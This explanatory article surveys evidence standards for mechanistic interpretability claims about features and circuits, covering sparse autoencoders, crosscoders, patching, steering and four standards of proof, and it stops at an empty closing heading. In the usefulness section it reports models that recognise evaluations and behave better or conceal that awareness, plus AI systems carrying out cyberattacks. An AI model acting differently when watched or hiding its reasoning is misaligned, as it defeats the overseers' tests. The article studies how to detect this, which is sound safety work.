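# Evidence standards for mechanistic interpretability claims about features and circuits

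## Features, circuits and five kinds of claim about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's parameters (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from a given input to an output). Behavioral tests, by contrast, record only which inputs lead to which outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that many researchers hope knowledge of the internals will help them detect and control dangerous behavior that such tests miss.

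Most findings in the field concern features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that the model represents internally. For example, a model may represent that the text is in French, that a bracket is still open, or that the user has asked for something dangerous. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out some task. Researchers commonly make five kinds of claim about a feature: that it persists across a model's layers, that specific components compute it, that several models share it, that only one model has it, or that a particular round of training created it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

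### How a transformer passes information along

Today's AI assistants are built on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

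A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which act one after the other. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Applying the rule over and over, back to the first layer, gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

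where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. The stream at layer 20 is therefore a plain sum of everything that the first twenty layers wrote. Whatever layer 10 added is still in the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues suspect that some parts of real models do exactly that, clearing space for later layers.

The attention module consists of several attention heads working side by side, each of which adds its own output to the stream. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. At position $t$, a head adds

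$$\Delta h_t = W_O W_V \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, h_{t'}.$$

The attention weights $A_{t,t'}$ determine which tokens the information comes from, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ determine which information moves and in what form it arrives. The MLP works on each position separately. It maps the vector $h$ into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and maps the result back to the original size, which gives $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries in the larger space are the neurons.

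Attention heads, MLP layers and neurons are components, meaning parts of the model that compute something. The residual stream is not a component because it only stores what components write to it. In a two-layer model with only attention heads, two heads can form a circuit that predicts how a repeated sequence continues, which neither head could do alone. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also stores the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next.

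### Why features are thought to be directions

Some neurons correspond closely to a single feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic.

The leading alternative is that a feature is a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is roughly the sum $\sum_i x_i d_i$. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues also give a reason to expect features to be directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can read a property stored along a direction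 in one step if its input weights line up with that direction. A property stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to read.

Directions also explain the mixed neurons. Here one needs cosine similarity, the standard measure of how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their length. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but if small cosine similarities are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, with some interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active. This is the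 superposition hypothesis, and if it holds, each neuron lies partly along many feature directions and responds to all of them. The residual stream has no neurons to inspect. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning.

This working picture has known gaps. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the weak claim that some concepts have directions from the strong claim that all do, and report that the strong claim fails for some models. Superposition is also unproven for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

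Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three definitions and lean toward one in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require that a feature be causally relevant to the expression of its concept, so a direction that tracks dangerous requests but affects nothing downstream would not count. A looser definition, in which a feature is whatever the model represents, has the advantage of leaving causal effect to be tested separately.

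### Dictionaries: the sparse autoencoder and the crosscoder

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

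ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each $j$ is a latent, $z_j$ is its activation, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The full set of latents is the dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in $h$. Training minimizes, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

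The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so the loss uses the sum of the activations instead. Researchers also typically fix the length of each decoder vector at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to match.

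This formula contains only terms for reconstruction and sparsity, so it does not ensure that the resulting latents match anything the model uses, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. This is why "latent" and "feature" are separate terms. A latent is one unit of a learned dictionary, and so a candidate for a feature. Someone who reads the texts on which a latent fires and labels it "requests for harmful instructions" is proposing a hypothesis about it.

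An SAE covers one place in one model. To follow features across several places, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. It takes in the activations of several layers and computes one shared set of latent activations from all of them together:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b^\ell_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d^\ell_j.$$

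A latent now has a single activation $z_j$ but a separate decoder vector $d_j^\ell$ for each layer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_\ell \|d_j^\ell\|_2.$$

Under this design, two layers have the same latent if one pattern of firing helps to reconstruct both, even if the latent's direction differs between them. Under an approach that fits a single set of directions to all layers, a feature would count as the same only if its direction did not change between layers. Because $z_j$ is computed from every layer at once, its value does not show which layer supplied the information.

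The same equations can be used to compare two models, which is known as model diffing. The index $\ell$ then runs over models, both models process the same text, and each latent has one decoder vector per model. If a latent's vector for one model has shrunk to zero, the natural interpretation is that only the other model has the feature.

How readily vectors shrink depends on how the penalty combines their lengths. It adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, so if a latent has a vector of length 1 for one model, a short vector of length $\varepsilon$ for the other increases the penalty by the full $\varepsilon$. If the penalty instead used the length of the single vector formed by concatenating the two, $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, the increase would be only about $\varepsilon^2/2$ for small $\varepsilon$. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the concatenated version may be preferable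 when one is not looking for features specific to a layer or a model. The version they used makes zeros more likely, which matters a good deal for claims of exclusivity.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers have four basic ways of checking what a direction or a component does.

Probing means training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe on layer 12 can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, the activations at that layer contain information about the difference, but the rest of the model may never use it.

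The other three change the model as it runs. Ablation removes a contribution, for instance by subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the residual stream, or by replacing a head's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the behavior degrades, the removed part mattered on those inputs. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another pathway may have compensated for the removed part.

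Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run, instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on "How do I build a bomb?" and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the model on "How do I build a boat?" with the saved output replacing the head's own. If the model now refuses to explain boats, the saved output carried whatever leads to refusal.

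In steering, researchers add a direction to the residual stream, $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and check whether the model's output changes. A change shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an edit can change an answer through a route that was inactive before the intervention.

### One latent, five claims

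Companies make a chat model by training a base model to predict ordinary text and then fine-tuning it on conversations. Suppose researchers find a latent in a chat model that fires when the user asks for harmful instructions and stays at zero otherwise. This example is invented, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar, real latent in a small model from Google. Assuming for now that the latent corresponds to a feature of the model, the researchers might make any of the following claims.

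1. **Persistence:** the feature persists from layer 10 to layer 20.
2. **Computation:** heads 3 and 7 of layer 9 compute it.
3. **Sharing:** a chat model that another company trained from scratch has it too.
4. **Exclusivity:** the base model lacks it.
5. **Creation:** fine-tuning created it.

Claims about features and circuits differ in content, regardless of how strict the tests for them are. Researchers also disagree about how strict those tests should be.

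Finding a feature in every layer does not show that it persists, because the model may recompute it along the way. Suppose the latent fires at every layer from 10 to 20. In one case, layer 9 writes the direction into the residual stream, and it stays there through layer 20. In another, the MLP of layer 12 cancels it, and heads in layer 13 attend to the words "build" and "bomb" and write it again. The two streams may look alike by layer 20, and if several layers share the rewriting, there may be no gap in between. Ablation could distinguish the two cases: if the direction is removed at layer 10, it is gone at layer 20 in the first case but comes back in the second.

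The claim that heads 3 and 7 compute the feature is independent of the preceding claims. The heads could compute the feature and a later layer could erase it by layer 12, or other components could compute it and it could still last to layer 20. Heads also move information between positions, so an MLP in layer 6 may have computed at the word "bomb" that the request is dangerous, and the two heads may only have copied the result to the end of the prompt. Ablating them would turn off the latent at the end of the prompt in either case, so the ablation would show that the heads are necessary for the feature to be present there, but not that they compute it.

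The other company's model might respond to the same requests with a feature of its own that different heads compute and that lasts for only three layers. Two models can therefore share a feature without sharing the circuit behind it. Comparing the two feature directions by cosine similarity first requires a translation between the models' residual streams, because the coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary and nothing makes two models trained from scratch use the same ones. A base model and its fine-tuned descendant are easier to compare because the descendant starts from the same coordinates.

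A feature can be both shared and exclusive because the two claims concern different pairs of models. The other company's chat model can have the feature while the base model lacks it. Calling a feature "exclusive" means little without specifying which models are being compared and on which inputs.

A feature can be exclusive to the chat model on the inputs used even if fine-tuning did not create it. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Suppose the researchers gave the chat model its prompts in that template but gave the base model the same requests as plain text, and the latent fires on the token that opens the reply. The plain text has no such token, so the latent never appears in the base model's activations. If the base model would also show the feature when its prompts had the tokens,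 then the difference came from the prompt format, not from fine-tuning.

Giving both models the same templated text removes that explanation but leaves a subtler one. The template markers may have been rare in the base model's training data, so it may represent the danger on the last word of the request, while the chat model represents it on the marker. Fine-tuning would then have changed where the feature appears. This is plausible because many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found activate mainly on template markers.

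If fine-tuning created the feature, the base model must have lacked it, so creation entails exclusivity for this pair. Inferring creation from exclusivity also requires that the inputs were comparable, that the tool would have found the feature in the base model had it been there, and that nothing else happened between the two models, such as an extra round of ordinary text prediction before fine-tuning on conversations. Even then, "created" can be too strong. The base model might already have a direction for violence of any kind, active on war reporting and crime novels, which fine-tuning narrowed to requests for help with violence. A crosscoder could list the narrowed version as a new latent, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one whose pattern of activation has shifted.

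## Four standards of evidence and the case for each

Suppose the researchers from the last example find a latent in the other company's chat model that fires on almost the same requests as theirs. Some colleagues would provisionally say that the two models share a feature. Others would first want to see that removing each latent stops its model from refusing. A more demanding colleague would ask what else could have produced that result, and a practical one would ask how the answer will be used.

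These reactions correspond to four standards of evidence: matching, intervention, identification and usefulness. The names are for convenience, and researchers do not sort themselves into camps by standard. Many people apply a loose standard when they explore a model and a stricter one when they publish.

### Matching

Under the matching standard, close similarity between latents is enough for a provisional claim. If the latents share a coordinate system, as in a base model and its fine-tuned version, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors. Otherwise, they usually run both models on the same text and correlate the latents' activations.

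The main advantage of comparing decoder vectors is that it takes little compute. For two dictionaries with a million latents each and 4,096 entries per decoder vector, comparing all the pairs requires about four quadrillion multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can finish in minutes. Ablating each latent of one dictionary on a hundred prompts would require a hundred million runs of the model.

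Those runs would also cover only the behavior that the researchers had decided to measure. An ablation experiment needs a hypothesis about what the latent does. A comparison produces a list of matched and unmatched latents without one, so the list may include some that nobody would have thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about evidence, grant that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration beyond any task defined in advance.

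Close matches are also unlikely to arise by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.016 for $n = 4096$. Even among a trillion random pairs, the highest value would be only about 0.11, so a pair at 0.8 needs an explanation other than chance. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because real activations are concentrated in some directions, so unrelated latents can resemble each other more than random vectors do. A fairer null control repeats the comparison on shuffled data or on a model with random weights.

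A good match doesn't show why the latents agree. Both models may represent danger, or one may represent danger and the other weapons, two topics that mostly appear in the same texts. The agreement may also come from how the dictionaries were trained. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent's recurrence across separately trained dictionaries does not validate its meaning. A defender of matching can accept all of this, because people expect to check a provisional claim. If matching cuts a million candidates down to two hundred, the slower tests become practical.

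### Intervention

Under the intervention standard, a claim about a feature needs a controlled change to the model that has the effect the claim predicts. Observation alone is not enough because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a common case in which a linear probe predicts a property with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behavior. More probing would not have revealed this problem.

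Neural networks suit this standard unusually well because a researcher can run one prompt twice, with and without a latent, and keep everything else the same up to the point of the edit. A doctor cannot test a drug this way, because one patient cannot take both the drug and the placebo on the same day.

How much such an experiment shows depends on its controls. Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim:

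| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature means | A label that rests only on selected texts that activate the feature | The label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples | The label also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| A feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding and leaked data |
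| A feature has a role in the mechanism | Features that activate together, or a change in behavior without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect on behavior | Inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways or of the circuit's dependencies |
| A feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other capabilities | Equally well-tuned baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

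A hard negative is an example that resembles the real cases but lacks the property, such as a news report about a bombing for the label "requests for harmful instructions". The third row matters most for claims about features and circuits. Under its standard, a striking steering demonstration without controls is weak evidence of a role in the mechanism, and a targeted intervention that works as predicted is only moderate evidence.

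One of the controls in the last column deals with a flaw in the tool itself. A dictionary never reconstructs an activation exactly. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors and $e$ is the reconstruction error, then

$$h = b + Dz + e.$$

Suppose researchers want to change the latent activations from $z$ to $z'$, for instance by setting one of them to zero. The obvious way is to decode $z'$ and put the result in place of $h$. But

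$$b + Dz' = h + D(z'-z) - e,$$

so this makes two changes at once, the intended one and the deletion of $e$. The error may contain information that the model needs, and the behavior can then get worse even if $z'$ equals $z$. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z).$$

If the edit sets only latent $j$ to zero, this is the familiar ablation, $h' = h - z_j d_j$.

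Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, 70% when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations, and 65% when the researchers also zero the latent. Comparing 90% with 65% would attribute the whole 25-point drop to the latent, although 20 of those points came from the reconstruction's inaccuracy.

Even if the error is kept, the edited activation may not resemble any that the model would produce by itself, so the survey lists further controls. A null edit runs activations through the whole procedure without changing any latent, which exposes the procedure's side effects. An edit of the same size in another direction shows whether any disturbance that large would have changed the behavior. Researchers can also set the latent to values it takes on real text, instead of extreme ones, and measure unrelated behavior to check for general damage.

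Even after all of these controls, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result supports a causal claim only about the manipulation, and that explaining what the unmodified model does requires further evidence.

### Identification

Lin and Liu (2026) generalize this reservation in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, under the slogan "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as the drop in refusals after an ablation, measures the effect of an intervention. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the result to support the stated cause over a rival one. They object when researchers report the metric as causal support without stating the condition.

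Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics. An economist who writes that a training program raised wages has to state the conditions under which comparing participants with non-participants would isolate the program's effect. One common condition is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining the program was unrelated to what they would have earned without it. Readers then know which assumption to challenge. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to state their assumptions in the same way, but not to adopt economists' methods.

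The claim that heads 3 and 7 of layer 9 compute the danger feature shows what the habit would involve. Suppose that patching the two heads' outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one makes the model refuse. On Lin and Liu's account, the causal claim rests on three assumptions about patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the two heads account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch does not wake up a parallel route that is normally dormant.
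- **Metric sufficiency:** the refusal rate measures recognition of danger, and not, for example, a general reluctance to answer.

The patch could have a large effect even if all three assumptions were false. Claims based on sparse autoencoders also assume that the dictionary recovers the model's own basis, that its latents don't break down into simpler ones, that each latent stands for a single concept, and that nothing causally relevant is missing.

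Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy used to identify the cause. The main text should number the assumptions and give reasons for believing each. Authors should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss which of the paper's claims would still hold if key assumptions failed. In the example, the researchers might write that they assume no other head carries the danger signal to the end of the prompt, and that they would drop this assumption if the model still refused after they ablated both heads.

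Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuit discovery and patching, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model describes what happens inside a network. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without stating assumptions separately, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished validation from causal support. Those two were critiques of existing methods, and the distinction was the topic of their research.

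Lin and Liu acknowledge that these numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They chose the papers deliberately, and a single coder read them. For a larger sample of thirty papers, they used two coders, who saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. The coders again found no dedicated section in any paper. Lin and Liu consider this finding robust, but it is much weaker than that, because an abstract is unlikely to show whether the main text has such a section.

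The other counts from the larger sample are uncertain too. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. The coders agreed only a little more than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rubric would have the same effect.

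Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, though. Any causal claim holds only under certain conditions, whether or not anyone writes them down. Lin and Liu reply to researchers who see the field as engineering that they can describe their results without causal vocabulary, in which case the requirement no longer applies. They reply to those who find formal disclosure premature that authors would only be stating assumptions their interventions already depend on. The objection that authors may paste in a standard list of assumptions seems harder to dismiss. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish substantive lists from perfunctory ones, which leaves most of the work to the reviewers.

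#### Three levels of causal question

The evidence a claim needs also depends on the kind of question it answers. Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped formalize causal reasoning. The first level is association, or whether A correlates with B. The second is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The third is counterfactual, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next.

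Refusal is their running example. At the first level, if the activations $h$ at some layer help to predict whether the model refuses ($y$), then $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, and researchers may say that refusal can be decoded from the layer. At the second level, they set the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compare $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The "do" means that they set the value rather than observed it. If the two probabilities differ, intervening at that layer changes refusals under the tested conditions, but this doesn't establish that they have found the refusal mechanism. At the third level, they take one harmful prompt that the model answered and ask what change in its activations would have made it refuse.

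Joshi and colleagues place the usual methods on the first two levels, although the conclusions that researchers hope for often go further:

| Method | Level | What the evidence supports | The stronger conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Association | A sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well | The latents are the model's unique set of concepts |
| Automatic description of latents | Association | The description predicts when the latent fires on unseen text | The latent stands for that concept |
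| Probing | Association | A classifier can read the property from the activations | The model computes with the property |
| Ablation or patching | Intervention | Changing the components changes behavior on the tested prompts | These components are the mechanism |
| Steering | Intervention | Adding the direction controls the behavior | The model represents the concept along this direction |

Comparing latents by similarity belongs on the first level as well.

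Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a component removed and see what happens, but they respond that a counterfactual also requires a decision about what to hold fixed, such as whether later layers may react to the removal. One of the open questions they list is when patching gives the counterfactual answer. Still, for one prompt and one precisely described edit, the gap between the second and third levels seems narrower in a transformer than in medicine.

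Uniqueness seems to be the bigger obstacle. Repeated success in editing heads 3 and 7 does not rule out other components that could have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. After an ablation of heads 3 and 7, "the heads compute the feature" and "the heads copy it from an earlier position" both remain in the class. If ablating the layer-6 MLP at the word "bomb" deactivates the latent at the end of the prompt, copying becomes more likely. On this view, the best next experiment is one that distinguishes between explanations in the class, because another success with the same two heads would add very little.

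In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than their evidence supported. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of the hierarchy, but concede that the use of these verbs may partly be disciplinary convention, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

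#### A checklist for auditors

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want to turn such principles into guidelines that outsiders can apply and that the research community keeps revising. Their checklist for minimal circuits, meaning small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task, has seven items:

1. evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behavior
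2. evidence that it is necessary
3. sparsity, so that the circuit is small
4. robustness on held-out data
5. causal validation through interventions
6. sanity checks against null baselines
7. stability across random seeds and across tie-breaks, the arbitrary choices between equally good candidates for removal.

Lan and colleagues also built a small tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and marks the items for which it finds evidence. They tried it on a toy account of how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The account passed most items but failed the ones on multiple initializations and tie-breaks. The tool checks only whether an explanation reports evidence, so a badly run experiment could pass. They do not present their guidelines as a definitive test of quality.

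A longer list of ten steps covers activation patching, from the choice of prompts to the reproduction of some of the results. They illustrate it with an invented audit of a medical model that has to label patients' descriptions as urgent or not. The study's authors claim to have found the components responsible, because patching them raises the probability of "urgent". The auditors recompute the effects with the logit difference,

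$$\Delta\ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}),$$

where $z$ is now the raw score that the model gives to a word before it turns scores into probabilities. Several of the effects vanish or even reverse, and the central claim fails.

Suppose the model gives 30% to "urgent", 30% to "non-urgent" and 40% to other words. If a patch reduces the other words to 10%, each label rises to 45%. The probability of "urgent" has gone up by half, but the logit difference is zero before and after because the two labels are still equally likely.

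### Usefulness

All of this takes time, and some researchers doubt that most questions are worth it. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which have an objective result and stand in for a real goal. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about progress toward that goal. They welcome exploration driven by curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate its findings. They also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

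They describe learning this from experience. The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how well they traded reconstruction against sparsity. Afterwards, it was unclear what a given reconstruction error meant for anything the team wanted to do. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on sparse latents to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

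Comparing a method with a simple baseline can show that the baseline works better. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers steered a Llama model toward a chosen output language. A direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, and the equivalent built from sparse autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not have caused the gap. Someone who only wants to control the language would still choose the simpler method.

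Nanda and colleagues' leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This was enough to conclude that the 0% was unreliable, even without a full account of how the model recognizes a test. Treating 8% as the model's true rate would require more evidence, including a check that subtracting unrelated directions of the same size does not also raise the rate.

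A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change of course. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms inside models, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the models' text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyberattacks on real targets, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

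In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers treated the descriptions as leads and used independent methods to support the findings.

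A lead can be worth following even if it is probably wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the lead is right, $c$ the cost of checking it, and $M$ the harm if the danger is real and everyone misses it. If a check would reveal the danger in time to prevent the harm, then checking pays on average when

$$pM > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{M}.$$

If missing a danger is a thousand times as bad as spending the effort on a check, a lead that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is still worth checking, because the expected benefit outweighs the effort by a factor of ten.

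Under the formula, an unreliable tool is useful only if its leads are right more often than the checks researchers would have chosen without it. Even then, weak evidence is enough only for the decision to look further. If a company releases a model because the tool found nothing, wrongly trusting that result leads to the large loss $M$. The usefulness standard therefore requires a great deal of evidence to close an investigation, though little to open one.

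Joshi and colleagues think this program implicitly depends on the identification it is meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy task but fail on the real goal. They cite the classifiers built on sparse latents, where the training data had not settled which features should generalize and the classifiers failed when the data changed. Lan and colleagues add that anyone who says a model "steers well" still has to define the phrase, and has to test again if the benchmark turns out not to resemble real use.

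A pragmatist can reply that more varied proxy tasks would expose such failures without any theory of identification. This reply is reasonable for failures that are frequent and easy to observe, but much less convincing for rare, catastrophic ones, which researchers may never see in testing.

### Where the four views part

What similarity proves depends partly on how researchers define a feature. If a feature is anything that a model represents, latents that respond alike in two models are direct evidence that both models have the same feature. Barez and colleagues' definition requires causal relevance, which no similarity score can establish on its own because it does not measure downstream effects. Researchers would resolve part of the dispute over matching and intervention by saying which definition they were using.

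The rest of the dispute is empirical and depends on how often editing each member of a closely matched pair has the same effect. If the effects are nearly always the same, matching is a reasonable substitute for intervention and takes less work. The rate may well vary with the models and the similarity threshold, so a good result for one pair of models would not establish that matching is reliable for another.

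People disagree more deeply about whether interventions reveal the model's natural computation, since an edit can have the expected effect through a pathway that was inactive before. Defenders of the intervention standard can respond by calling for better controls, and the stronger evidence in Lamsiyah and colleagues' table includes tests of other pathways. But controls only address rival explanations that researchers have thought of. Supporters of identification want the remaining assumption, that no unknown pathway explains the result, stated explicitly so that readers can challenge it.

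All the methods have trouble showing that something is absent. A dictionary may spread a concept over several latents or fold it into a more specialized one, so Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding that information is absent because a latent is inactive. Ablation may have no effect because another pathway compensates or because, as Lin and Liu point out, the model spreads the representation over many units. The problem is acute for matching, because its only evidence that a feature is exclusive is the failure to find a partner for it.

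A negative result is worth only as much as the method's ability to find the feature. Suppose a feature is as likely to be present as absent, and the method never reports one that isn't there but misses a share $m$ of those that are. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the feature is there anyway is

$$\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

This is about 9% if the miss rate is 10%, and one in three if it is 50%. Researchers can estimate $m$ on networks whose mechanisms they already know, and Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Researchers should also disclose the assumption that the same miss rate applies to a large commercial model.

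The views also differ on who has to prove a claim, and when. Lin and Liu put the burden on authors at the time of publication. Lan and colleagues would spread it among researchers over time, through a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. Under the matching standard, a claim is a candidate until somebody tests it. That is fair as long as readers know its status, but a later paper can easily cite the candidate as an established shared feature. Under the usefulness standard, the burden depends on the consequences of being wrong. An auditor who suspects a dangerous feature needs only enough evidence to justify a closer look, while a company that cites the feature's absence as a reason to release the model has to show that its search would have found the feature.

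## Whether a feature belongs to the model or to the tool that found it

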